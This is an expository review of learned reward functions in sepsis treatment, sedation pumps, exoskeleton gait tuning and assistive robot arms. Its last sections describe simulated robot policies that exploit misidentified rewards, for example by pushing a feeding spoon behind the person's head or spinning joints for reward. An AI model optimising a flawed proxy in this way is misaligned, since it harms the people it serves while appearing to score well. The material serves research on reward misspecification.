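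Yu and Huang do not publish the learned weights, so readers can't check whether they have the right signs. The terms for lactate and clotting time, as the paper defines them, rise when the patient gets worse, so both should have negative weights. The learned policies also use about 35 per cent less vasopressor than the doctors did, whereas the AI Clinician, trained on patients at the same hospital, would have used more than the doctors.

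### Preferences from discharge summaries

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, learned from doctors' written accounts of how treatment went. They gave a language model the discharge summaries for 25,370 sepsis patients and had it score each stay:

1. Death after rapid deterioration
2. Death after a long or largely irreversible decline
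3. Survival with severe lasting complications or close to the end of life
4. Survival with partial recovery
5. Survival with good recovery

The language model also rated each summary from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72 per cent of the time, and two clinicians gave the same score 74 per cent of the time.

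The training program then compares pairs of stays with different scores. For a better stay A and a worse stay B, it minimises

loss = w × log(1 + exp(m − (R(A) − R(B))))

R is the total reward for a stay, and w is the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. The margin m grows with the difference in scores. With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the usual loss for the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A scores 5 and B scores 3, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8. Then w = 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1.00 if A's reward is one point higher than B's and 0.18 if it is three points higher, so training widens the gap between their rewards. A small extra term keeps the rewards from growing too large.

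The reward is a neural network that takes 48 clinical variables and the doses of fluid and vasopressor, so it has no list of weights to read. Tan and colleagues compared it with three hand-written rewards by measuring how closely each patient's total reward tracked several outcomes. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be perfect:

| Outcome | Learned from notes | Survival only | Organ failure, lactate and survival | Early-warning score |
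|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.63 | −0.48 |
| Days without organ support in the first week | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Time until shock resolved | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Independence at discharge | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The learned reward tracked recovery better and death slightly less well. Some of its advantage on recovery comes from the labels, because the scoring instructions told the language model to consider where patients went after discharge and whether they still needed life support.

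The early-warning reward is also a weak baseline. Every four hours it deducts up to 1 point for abnormal vital signs, but it deducts only 1 point for a death. A patient who dies after 12 hours with a warning score of 14 out of 20 loses 2 × 0.7 + 1 = 2.4 points. A patient who survives 72 hours with an average score of 7 loses 17 × 0.35 = 5.95 points. The reward therefore ranks the death above the survival, the same fault that Murray and colleagues warn about in OVISS.

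Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward and measured how far the doctors' doses were from the doses that policy would have given. For each standard deviation farther from the policy learned from notes, patients had 0.84 fewer days without organ support, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival-only policy. The link with mortality was about the same for both policies. The pattern also held, with smaller differences, for 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

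This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the distance partly measures how much of the drugs each patient received. A policy that favours low doses will be furthest from the treatment of patients on high doses, who tend to be the sickest, and adjusting for how ill they were at the start removes only part of the difference. Even when a policy chose doses at random, patients whose treatment was further from it had slightly more days without organ support. On a five-level scale, a random dose is on average 2 levels away from no drug and 1.2 levels away from the middle dose, so patients who needed no drugs appear to have done well because their treatment differed from the policy's. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations that do not establish cause.

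The same confounding can affect the reward itself, because the network takes the doses as input while it learns which stays went badly. In the earlier example of frail and robust patients, it would learn to score the high dose lower, even though the dose made no difference.

### A staffing limit read as a preference

IRL assumes that doctors mostly choose what they consider best. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients who become ready to breathe without a ventilator during the day and 100 at night. Doctors want to take 80 of each group off, but someone has to watch each patient closely for the first hour afterwards. At night, the only available nurse has time to watch 10 of the 80, and the records don't mention this limit.

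With two options, the Boltzmann model infers the difference in reward from the logarithm of the odds:

| | Taken off | Left on | Inferred advantage of taking a patient off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80 | 20 | log(80/20) = 1.4 |
| Night | 10 | 90 | log(10/90) = −2.2 |

The doctors' values are the same day and night, but the learned reward for taking a patient off the ventilator is 3.6 points lower at night. A policy that maximises this reward takes nobody off at night, even after the hospital hires more nurses. If the designers leave out the time of day, the combined figures are 90 patients taken off and 110 left on, which gives taking a patient off an advantage of −0.2. The policy would then leave all 200 patients on the ventilator.

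Learning only from daytime decisions would recover the correct 1.4, but the designers would have to know about the staffing limit. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to look for such gaps in the records by finding the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctors' actions look optimal. If a small change explains a lot of odd behaviour, the designers could ask ward staff what the records leave out, but the method can't establish which explanation is true.

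Habit and incomplete knowledge cause similar errors. If every doctor on a ward follows an outdated protocol, the algorithm infers that they value whatever the protocol produces. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) raises the related concern that policies which appear to outperform doctors in old records may be elaborate imitations of flawed practice.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases where clinicians override a program's advice. An override is a more direct sign that someone considered the advice and rejected it. But if a doctor overrides a recommendation at night because no nurse is available, the override would still look like disagreement unless the system also records the reason.

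Discharge summaries avoid this mistake because their labels depend on how the patient fared rather than on what the doctor chose. The summaries still reflect what the writer considered worth mentioning.

### Hand-written rewards disagree too

Researchers who write the reward themselves also have to make choices that are hard to justify. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three kinds of hand-written reward. The first scores only survival or death, on the AI Clinician's 100-point scale, the second scores changes in the patient's condition, and the third combines both. For sepsis, the survival reward led to a much lower estimated value (−45.3) than the second (−13.1) or third (−17.7). For dialysis, the three values were similar (−35.0, −39.0 and −35.6), with wide margins of error. Xu and colleagues judged all the policies by a reward that another language model had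 written, so the comparison also depends on an arbitrary objective.

They argue that mortality should be used to test a reward, not as the reward itself, because strong patients may survive poor treatment and very ill ones may die despite good treatment. Komorowski and colleagues take the opposite view. Xu and colleagues also found signs that combined rewards let a program earn reward for keeping patients stable without helping them recover.

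Other recent sepsis rewards differ just as much. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an organ-failure score, SOFA, rather than a reward based only on the final outcome. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives 15 points for survival and deducts 15 for death and 10 for violating treatment guidelines. It also deducts 1.52 points when lactate rises by one unit, as much as for a 12-point rise in SOFA, which has a maximum of 24. A guideline violation counts as much as a 33-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. On the same scale, Festor and colleagues' penalty for a hazardous decision was equivalent to 15 points.

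Xu and colleagues' alternative is to have a language model write the reward as program code. The code scores changes in a "health potential" and subtracts a charge for treatment. They say the potential's decay over time forces the program to stabilise patients early. But this is the same form as the shaping terms described earlier, so the intermediate values cancel. Over T steps, the discounted total is

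γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) − treatment charges

If two patients start in the same condition, receive the same treatment and are equally healthy at the same final hour, they have the same total, even if one recovered two days sooner.

These disagreements weaken the objection that learning a reward replaces sound clinical judgement with guesswork, but they don't show that the learned reward is better. Researchers also still make some choices by hand. Yu and colleagues wrote all seven terms themselves, and Tan and colleagues wrote the five categories.

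### Whose values count

Some of those choices are value judgments. Tan and colleagues' scale ranks a long decline before death above a sudden one, though some patients would rank them the other way. The scoring instructions also class a move to hospice care, or a decision not to escalate treatment, as a poor outcome, even though either may have been right for a patient who asked for comfort care. A reward trained on these labels can penalize outcomes that patients chose.

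Patients and clinicians can disagree even about routine treatment. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite a survey on cholesterol-lowering drugs in which both groups ranked six attributes. Patients ranked the way they take the drug second and how often they take it third, after the risk of liver damage. Clinicians ranked these two attributes last.

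PiPrO is a method for combining the views of communities and physicians. Templin and colleagues created 10,000 artificial cases and used a language model to represent each one from a community's perspective and from a physician's. A small network makes a prediction from each version, and a number called alpha sets how much each prediction counts, from only the physician's at 0 to only the community's at 1. PiPrO adjusts alpha according to how well its recommendations match simulated feedback from the two groups.

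As expected, alpha moved towards the physicians when Templin and colleagues added random errors to the community feedback, and towards the community when they biased the physicians' feedback. But alpha often went close to 0 or 1, although predictions were most accurate when alpha was between about 0.4 and 0.6. It rose almost to 1 even when neither group's feedback had added errors or bias.

The simulation also treats both groups' feedback as imperfect reports of one true outcome, such as whether a patient will keep taking a drug. But preferring a weekly injection to a daily pill isn't an error about that outcome. Alpha therefore reflects whose feedback is more useful to the program, and someone still has to decide whose preferences should prevail. A single value of alpha for everybody also can't represent patients who want different things.

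No patients, community members or clinicians took part, so the study didn't test whether people could express their preferences in this form, whether they would accept the recommendations or whether their health would improve. Templin and colleagues propose a trial in which clinicians and patients record their preferences and reasons. Researchers would introduce recommendations at random or in stages and track symptoms, side effects and use of the treatment. In intensive care, many patients are too ill or too heavily sedated to answer, so preferences would often have to come from earlier statements or from relatives.

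### What an infusion pump would need

These policies have been studied only in records or simulations. A closed-loop infusion pump would measure the patient, choose a dose and give it without waiting for a doctor. In Yu and colleagues' test data, the learned policy chose a different sedative level from the doctors at about 46 per cent of steps, or about 66 times a day. Their results don't show which of those choices would have been harmful.

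The manufacturer would first need evidence that the reward covers what the drug is for. The 2019 reward has no term for pain or wakefulness, so a pump could score higher by sedating an agitated patient more deeply than necessary to bring the heart rate into range. Adding a term for pain alone would not be enough. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) examined records of 47,144 stays and found that policies trained for both pain relief and survival were associated with lower mortality, while policies trained for pain relief alone were not.

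The pump would also have to work with only the information available at the time. Yu and colleagues filled gaps between measurements by fitting a curve to each patient's records. A curve fitted to the whole stay uses later measurements to estimate earlier ones, and a pump wouldn't have those later measurements. Engineers would have to repeat the tests using only past data, and include late laboratory results, readings from loose sensors and readings from the wrong patient. Xu and colleagues' reward gives less weight to old measurements, but that doesn't determine what dose a pump should give when it has lost the signal.

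Hospital records show how patients responded while staff watched them and corrected doses, but they can't show what happens when a pump repeatedly reacts to the effects of its own doses. If a drug takes several minutes to act, the pump could give too much before the first dose has worked. Engineers could look for this in simulations of patients with different sensitivities to the drug, then on test equipment with realistic delays and faults.

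Limits on the total dose and on how fast the dose can change should work independently of the reward. A safety case would need evidence that these limits are right for the patients concerned, that staff notice alarms in time, and that the pump has a safe fallback. Stopping the infusion isn't always safe, because a patient who depends on a vasopressor may lose blood pressure within minutes.

Only then would it make sense to run the system silently beside patients, next to study it with a clinician approving each change, and finally to test automatic dosing in a randomised trial. To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious overdoses occur less than once in 1,000 patient-days, the trial would need about 3,000 patient-days without one.

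## Walking exoskeletons tuned to the wearer's preferences

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that straps to the body. Some do all the work of walking for people who can't move their legs, and others add a small push at the hip or ankle for people who can walk but tire easily. Unlike many intensive-care patients, a person in an exoskeleton can try two settings and say which feels better. Several research groups use preference learning to turn these answers into a personal reward function, which they call the wearer's utility.

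Researchers ask wearers which gaits they prefer because nobody has a formula for comfort. Engineers often tune exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer uses, which they can estimate from breathing, but this doesn't work for a device that carries its wearer. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues recorded energy use in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) and found that it didn't indicate which gaits people preferred, because the wearers didn't have to make an effort to walk.

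### From one answer to the next gait

The wearer tries two gaits and says which is better. After each comparison, a program updates its estimate of how much the wearer likes each gait and uses the new estimates to choose what to try next.

Suppose the wearer compares steps of 14 cm and 10 cm. Before the first answer, the program has no reason to favour either, so it gives both an estimated utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It also assumes that a person's judgement of any one walk includes a random error of the same size. The wearer then prefers 14 cm:

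| Step length | Estimate before the answer | Estimate after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm | 0 ± 1 | 0.40 ± 0.92 |
| 10 cm | 0 ± 1 | −0.40 ± 0.92 |
| 15 cm (not yet tried) | 0 ± 1 | 0.32 ± 0.95 |

The estimate for 15 cm rises even though the wearer has never tried it, because the model assumes that similar gaits have similar utilities. The example uses a correlation of 0.8 between 14 and 15 cm, and no correlation between 10 cm and either of them. Without some such assumption, the wearer would have to try every gait.

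The probability that the wearer actually prefers 14 cm to 10 cm has risen from 50 to 75 per cent. A second identical answer would raise it to 87.5 per cent, and an opposite one would return it to 50.

CoSpar, the program that Tucker and colleagues built in 2019, chooses the next gait by Thompson sampling. It draws one possible set of utilities at random from the model and selects the gait that scores highest in that draw. After the first answer in the example, 14 cm would score higher than 10 cm in three draws out of four. The program therefore mostly tests gaits that look promising, but it sometimes returns to the others in case an earlier answer was a mistake.

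### CoSpar and LineCoSpar

Tucker and colleagues tested CoSpar on Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that walks without crutches. Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, with step lengths drawn from 15 options between 8 and 18 cm. They compared each gait with the one before, because people find it hard to remember more than two. They could also ask for steps 1 or 2 cm longer or shorter, and the program recorded each request as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried.

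Each person then walked with three step lengths that the program had rated high, middling and low, without being told the ratings. All three people ranked the step lengths in the order the program predicted. A random guess has a one in six chance of matching that order, so the chance of all three people matching it by luck is 1 in 216. One of them also tuned two parameters at a time, with similar success.

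CoSpar becomes too slow with six parameters. Ten values for each would give a million gaits, and the model must track the correlation between every pair of gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with LineCoSpar. At each step, LineCoSpar draws a random line through the best gait so far and considers only the gaits on that line and those that already have feedback. It also replaces the bell-shaped error in the example with the Bradley–Terry formula, which worked better in tests.

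Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton tuned the length, duration, width and height of their steps and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each tried 30 gaits in about an hour. They then compared the program's final choice with four random gaits, without knowing that this test had begun.

Four people preferred the program's choice in all four comparisons, one preferred it in three, and one preferred it in only one. The total of 20 out of 24 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. But four comparisons are weak evidence about any one wearer, since a person with no preference has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the program's gait all four times. The wearer who preferred it only once would have ended up with a gait that felt worse than three of the four random ones.

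### Two hip exoskeletons

*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) uses eWalk, a 5 kg device that assists the hips of people who can already walk. Six numbers describe its torque, or turning force, over one stride, three each for extension (moving the leg backwards) and flexion (moving it forwards): the size of the peak, its timing and how long the torque takes to build up.

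Eight healthy volunteers each made 12 comparisons while walking on a treadmill at 1.1 m/s. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one torque profile, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another profile. The walking took about nine minutes per person, not counting the time to answer.

The learned reward is a weighted sum of the six numbers, so it is much easier to read than LineCoSpar's model. However, a weighted sum is always highest at the edge of the allowed range. Suppose the weight on peak torque is 0.5 points per newton-metre (Nm). With eWalk's limits of 5 to 8 Nm, the reward is highest at 8 Nm, and if an engineer raised the upper limit to 15 Nm, it would be highest at 15 Nm. A linear reward can't represent a wearer who likes 6.5 Nm and dislikes anything stronger. Approving the weights would therefore do little to control how hard the device pushes, because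 that depends on the limit. Ramella and colleagues list the linear reward among the limitations of their study.

The program chose from a batch of 40 random profiles, and few of those would be close to the best limit in all six ranges at once, so the learned profiles didn't all end up at the edges. But the extension torque peaked at 10.9 per cent of the stride on average, near the lower end of the allowed range of 10 to 20 per cent, and some wearers might have liked an even earlier peak.

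After a rest, the volunteers compared their learned profile with altered versions of it. Most chose the learned one, but four of the eight did not when the build-up times were altered. Ramella and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to build-up time once the size and timing of the peak suit them. If so, the large differences between wearers' learned build-up times are probably noise rather than personal taste.

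*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of a 3.8 kg hip exoskeleton. Its program also tunes six numbers, which set the size and timing of the torque at three points in the stride. The program scores each candidate by its estimated utility plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the step-length example, the study's initial bonus of 1.58 standard deviations would give scores of 1.85 for 14 cm, 1.82 for the untried 15 cm and 1.05 for 10 cm. The program takes 90 per cent of its candidates from around the settings the wearer seems to like.

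Five healthy people aged 23 to 27, already familiar with the device, made 20 comparisons in each run of about 21 minutes. They repeated the procedure at three walking speeds. In test comparisons, they preferred the learned setting to a random one 90.7 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues give the number of test comparisons per run as two in one place and five in another. Five fits the results better, because two runs per person at each speed would then give 150 comparisons, and 136 out of 150 is 90.7 per cent.

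According to the abstract, the learned settings cut energy use by 14.5 to 15.4 per cent "compared to unassisted walking", which here means walking with the device on but switched off. Compared with not wearing it, the saving was 8.6 to 13.0 per cent on the treadmill and 4.5 per cent outdoors, and only two or three people took part in these tests.

None of the four studies compared the learned setting with a well-chosen standard one, which would be harder to beat than a random setting. *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025) compared personalised, standard and random gaits, and its unimpaired volunteers noticed little difference. That study based the personalised gaits on body measurements and walking speed, so preference learning may do better. Until someone tests whether it does, it is unclear how much wearers gain from a personal reward, and one standard setting would be much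 easier to assess.

### Safety from fixed limits

In all four studies, the learned utility chooses only among settings that engineers have allowed beforehand:

| Device | Allowed settings | Basis for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Atalante | A library of precomputed gaits | An optimisation program that imposes conditions for stable walking and other physical limits |
| eWalk | Peak torque of 5 to 8 Nm, within set ranges of timing | The engineers' judgement of what would stay comfortable (the motors can produce 32 Nm) |
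| Liu and colleagues' device | A "safe region" for all six numbers | Set by hand, with torques scaled to about 15 per cent of what the human hip produces |

The program can't go above 8 Nm, however much a wearer seems to like strong assistance. If the limits are right, a mistaken utility can leave the wearer uncomfortable but not in danger. The limits are stronger protection than the 30-point penalty in the retrained AI Clinician, which a large enough expected benefit could outweigh. DriveIRL's safety filter has a similar role to these limits.

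The limits have to protect the wearer during learning as well as afterwards. People have to walk in bad gaits to reject them, so every allowed setting must be safe for a beginner trying it for the first time. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolbox that can avoid gaits the wearer is likely to rate badly. It tries a gait only if the estimated utility plus an allowance for uncertainty is above a threshold. This spares the wearer some discomfort, but it relies on the wearer's ratings, so it would not exclude a gait that feels fine but does harm.

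Limiting each number separately doesn't guarantee that every combination is safe. If eWalk's program works to one decimal place, its six ranges allow about 100 billion profiles. An assessor could test the 64 combinations in which every number is at its minimum or maximum, but a harmful combination might lie in between. Atalante's library avoids part of this problem because the optimisation program checks each gait as a whole. Its stability guarantee still depends on a mathematical model of walking and on the motors following the planned motion closely.

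eWalk's controller also has to detect where the wearer is in the stride. If someone stumbles and the software misjudges this, a permitted torque can arrive at the wrong moment. A safety case would need tests of stumbles, sudden stops and sensor faults, and none of these tests depends on the learned reward.

Even a validation test can go outside the allowed torque range. Ramella and colleagues raised or lowered the peak torque by 2 Nm, but the range is only 3 Nm wide, so at least one of the two resulting values always falls outside it. For example, a learned peak of 7 Nm would become 9 Nm unless the software reduced it.

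### When comfort and health conflict

None of the four studies measured joint load, falls or the benefit of treatment. Their measurements show why an assessor would have to ask about these outcomes separately.

Ramella and colleagues found that people chose torques that moved with their legs rather than against them, so less of the device's power was wasted. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the thigh muscles were 6.7 to 31.5 per cent less active over a stride with the device than without it. This helps someone who tires easily when walking, but a patient who wears the device to rebuild strength after a stroke may need those muscles to work harder. A reward for comfort could then work against the treatment even if the patient answers every question honestly.

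Preferences may also affect the risk of falling. In a statically stable gait, the wearer's weight stays above the feet, so they could in principle stop at any moment. In a more dynamic gait, the body moves ahead of the foot and the next step catches it. In the LineCoSpar study, a measure that favours static stability predicted all of one person's choices, and a measure that favours dynamic stability predicted all of another's. Both people used gaits from the same library of stable gaits, but if a motor failed halfway through a step, the more dynamic gait would probably leave less time to recover. A volunteer who has never fallen in the device has little reason to consider this when choosing between gaits.

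Tucker and colleagues write that the dynamic measure captures the preferences of five of the six people, but in their results the measure alone predicted only 50 per cent of one person's choices and 37.5 per cent of another's. An engineer who used it as a general formula for comfort would have misjudged the preferences of half the group.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a rehabilitation program could learn from patients' feedback and clinicians' evaluations together. This needs care because their program treats "no preference" as one vote for each setting. If a patient preferred setting A and a physiotherapist preferred setting B, the program would record the same data as if neither minded. The physiotherapist could instead set a limit, such as a minimum amount of work for the weaker leg, and the patient could choose within it. This would give the patient less say, so the physiotherapist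 should be able to justify each limit.

### Answers that change with practice and fatigue

The volunteers in *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* generally found the last gait they tried more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever gait it was. They seem to have been getting used to the device. If practice adds 0.5 to the later gait's utility, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the second of two identical gaits 62 per cent of the time.

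Randomising the order turns this bias into noise, and Ramella and colleagues did so in their validation test. CoSpar and LineCoSpar can't randomise the order while they learn, because they compare each new gait with the previous one. A wearer who is still learning to walk in the device will tend to favour the most recent gait. Fatigue has the opposite effect, and the two don't necessarily cancel out.

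To limit fatigue, Liu and colleagues gave people a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's testing under two hours. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for methods that need fewer trials. It also points out that two settings are hard to compare fairly because the wearer's body is rarely in the same state for both.

Asking for more answers would make the estimates more precise but the sessions longer. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) studied ankle and elbow devices on nine healthy adults. For the ankle, it collected 101 ratings and 100 comparisons at each walking speed. When a rating contradicted a comparison, participants repeated both until the two matched. This gives cleaner data for learning but removes the inconsistency an assessor would want to measure.

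All four preference studies ran their final test soon after the learning, so they don't show whether the wearer would choose the same setting a month later, after much more practice. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues left changing preferences to future work. Until there is evidence on this, a manufacturer would have to decide how often to repeat the tuning without knowing how long a result lasts.

### Wearers who can't feel or can't easily answer

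Atalante is meant for people with impaired leg movement, but all of these experiments used healthy volunteers. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Some have little or no feeling in their legs, so they may not notice a strap that is damaging the skin or a joint that is close to its limit. Their answers would then reflect balance, speed and what they feel in the upper body, and two gaits that differ only in pressure on the skin of the legs would seem equally good to them.

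When the wearer has no preference, LineCoSpar adds nothing to its data, whereas Liu and colleagues' program adds a vote for each setting, which leaves its estimates unchanged but reduces their uncertainty. After many such answers, Liu's program would rate the two gaits as equally good with high confidence. That makes sense for a wearer who can feel both gaits, but it could be dangerous for one who can't. Pressure sensors and regular skin checks would then have to provide the missing information, and their results should restrict the allowed settings rather than count as another preference.

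A comparison needs only one of two answers, so it may suit people who have difficulty speaking. Mistakes are likely to be more common if they also find it hard to press a button. In simulations, LineCoSpar tolerated some wrong answers but did worse as the answers became more random. Suggestions are less reliable than choices, even for people who speak easily. Tucker and colleagues note in *POLAR* that a wearer may ask for a faster gait and then dislike it. A carer could answer on the wearer's behalf, but the program would learn the carer's idea of comfort.

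### A different reward for every wearer

In the LineCoSpar study, the tallest person (1.85 m) ended up with the shortest step (8.4 cm), while someone 1.66 m tall had the longest (17.7 cm). Liu and colleagues also found that the learned torques differed between people and between walking speeds. A manufacturer with 1,000 customers would have at least 1,000 learned rewards, and each could change whenever the wearer repeated the tuning. An assessor can't examine them all before the device goes on sale.

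The assessor can examine the limits on the exoskeleton's settings, and these limits may be the same for every wearer. The manufacturer would have to show that every allowed setting is safe for every kind of person who may wear the device. Tests on healthy young adults are weak evidence for an older person with fragile bones, who might need a torque limit below 8 Nm. A clinician may therefore have to set some limits for each wearer before the tuning starts.

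The assessor can also ask how often the tuning procedure fails. LineCoSpar's choice did badly in the test for one of the six participants, but with so few participants, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, the manufacturer would need to test 59 wearers in a row without a failure, and those wearers would have to be representative of the people who will use the device.

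A final check after each tuning could catch many of the failures. The wearer would compare the learned setting with a standard one six times, in random order and without knowing which was which, and the device would use the learned setting only if the wearer preferred it every time. A learned setting no better than the standard would pass once in 64 attempts. The check would work only for wearers who can feel the difference between the settings. It would add a few minutes to each session and give the manufacturer a record for every wearer, which would be useful to regulators because the device changes after sale.

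## Assistive robot arms that learn the wrong reward

In the exoskeleton studies, the learned reward could only choose among settings that engineers had already approved. A robot arm that feeds someone has far more freedom because it can move a spoon almost anywhere around the person's head. If its learned reward overrates positions that the training data barely covered, the arm may move to them because of that error.

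Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They gave the learning program tens of thousands of error-free answers, which few real projects could collect. The learned rewards predicted new answers very well, but robots trained on them mostly did badly.

### Accurate predictions, poor robots

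The main experiment had three tasks. One robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, another scratches an itch on a person's arm, and a simple two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Each task has a hand-written "true" reward, which the learning program never sees. For feeding, it covers the spoon's distance from the mouth, how much food arrives or falls, and the force on the person, among other things. Tien and colleagues followed the same procedure for each task:

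1. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions with random ones to produce 324 attempts of varying quality.
2. They compared every attempt with every other, which makes 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to decide which of each pair a person would prefer.
3. They fitted a neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula.
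4. They trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps and measured its performance with the true one.

They also tested the learned reward on 1,770 comparisons between attempts that it had not seen:

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
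| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Errors in the learned reward, rather than poor training, caused the low success rates. The policy trained on the learned feeding reward scored 277 under that reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored only 124 under it.

More data helped with feeding, where success rose from 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons to 43.7 per cent with 7,140 and 60.3 per cent with the full set. The success rate for itch scratching never rose above 1.3 per cent.

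### How the spoon ends up behind the head

In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so movement towards the back of the head was correlated with better feeding. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Such movement brings the spoon closer until it passes the mouth and then takes it farther away, but the data contained few examples from past the mouth to correct the mistake. The arm then learned in training to move the spoon past the mouth, because the learned reward kept rising.

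A simplified version with three behaviours shows how such a reward can still predict people's choices well. The true reward deducts a point for every centimetre between the spoon and the mouth. The learned reward deducts a point for every centimetre the spoon is in front of the mouth, but adds a point for every centimetre it is behind the mouth.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts in the data | True reward | Learned reward |
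|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 20 cm in front of the mouth | 50% | −20 | −20 |
| Reaches the mouth | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Goes 30 cm behind it | 1% | −30 | +30 |

Among pairs of different behaviours drawn at random from these data, 96 per cent compare stopping short with reaching the mouth. The learned reward ranks all of these pairs correctly and the other 4 per cent incorrectly, so an assessor would see an accuracy of 96 per cent. But a policy that maximises this reward sends the arm behind the head every time. The average true reward falls from −10.3 in the data to −30. This is the worst possible result, with a regret (the shortfall from the best possible true reward) of 30 points.

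The reaching arm failed because its learned reward depended on an irrelevant input, joint speed. In the training data, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the network learned to add a little reward for speed. The trained arm folded up and spun much faster than in any training attempt, so that small reward grew into a high score.

### Distractors, mistakes and missing information

Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching arm, almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing inputs did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which any feeding reward needs. A reviewer could therefore approve every input and still miss this error.

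Tien and colleagues also simulated people who sometimes choose the worse of two attempts, give less weight to the early part of an attempt, or skip pairs in which both attempts are bad. These answers made the policies much worse, even though the learned rewards still judged new comparisons accurately. One reward with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent, learned from fewer comparisons. In another test, the simulated person mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs, and collecting more answers of this quality seemed to make the policy worse.

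For feeding, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward on the training data than the one learned from perfect answers (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165, where 0 means equivalent). It was further away on the behaviour that training produced (0.164 against 0.130), so an assessor who looked only at the training data would have picked the wrong reward.

Missing information had the largest effect. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the robot had enough information to act well even though the reward network had too little to learn what people wanted. The 97.3 per cent success rate is well above the 60.3 per cent in the main feeding test, so the results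 depend a good deal on the set-up.

For itch scratching, the network had all the measurements it needed but failed to learn the combination of contact, movement and force that makes up a scratch. A larger network, more data and fewer irrelevant inputs didn't solve this. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. Someone who understands the task may therefore have to define the important events by hand.

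The experiments were all simulated, and a formula gave the answers instead of people. The success rates can't be applied to real feeding robots, but people's answers would probably be less consistent than the formula's were in the main experiment.

### A guarantee about averages

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, put the problem in mathematical form. They start with a base policy, such as the behaviour in the training data, and a proxy, meaning any written or learned reward that stands in for the true one. The two rewards have a correlation r under the base policy. A new policy π may do only things that the base policy sometimes does. They prove that

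true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains are π's improvements in average reward over the base policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how far π departs from the base policy. It grows quickly when π often does something the base policy rarely does.

In the spoon example, r is 0.84, which looks like a good proxy. For a policy that always does one thing, χ² is 1 divided by that behaviour's share of the data, minus 1:

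| New policy | χ² | Proxy gain / σ′ | Penalty under the root | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the mouth | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Always goes behind the head | 99 | 3.70 | 5.43 | −21.0 | −19.7 |

Without the penalty, going behind the head scores higher than reaching the mouth, but the penalty reverses that order. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend training on the proxy minus this penalty.

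However, the guarantee covers only the average true reward. A policy can mix behaviours, and the mixture with the highest penalised score reaches the mouth in about 92 per cent of attempts and goes behind the head in about 8 per cent. The average true reward improves from −10.3 to about −2.3, but the dangerous behaviour becomes eight times as common. A safety case would still need a separate limit on the hazard.

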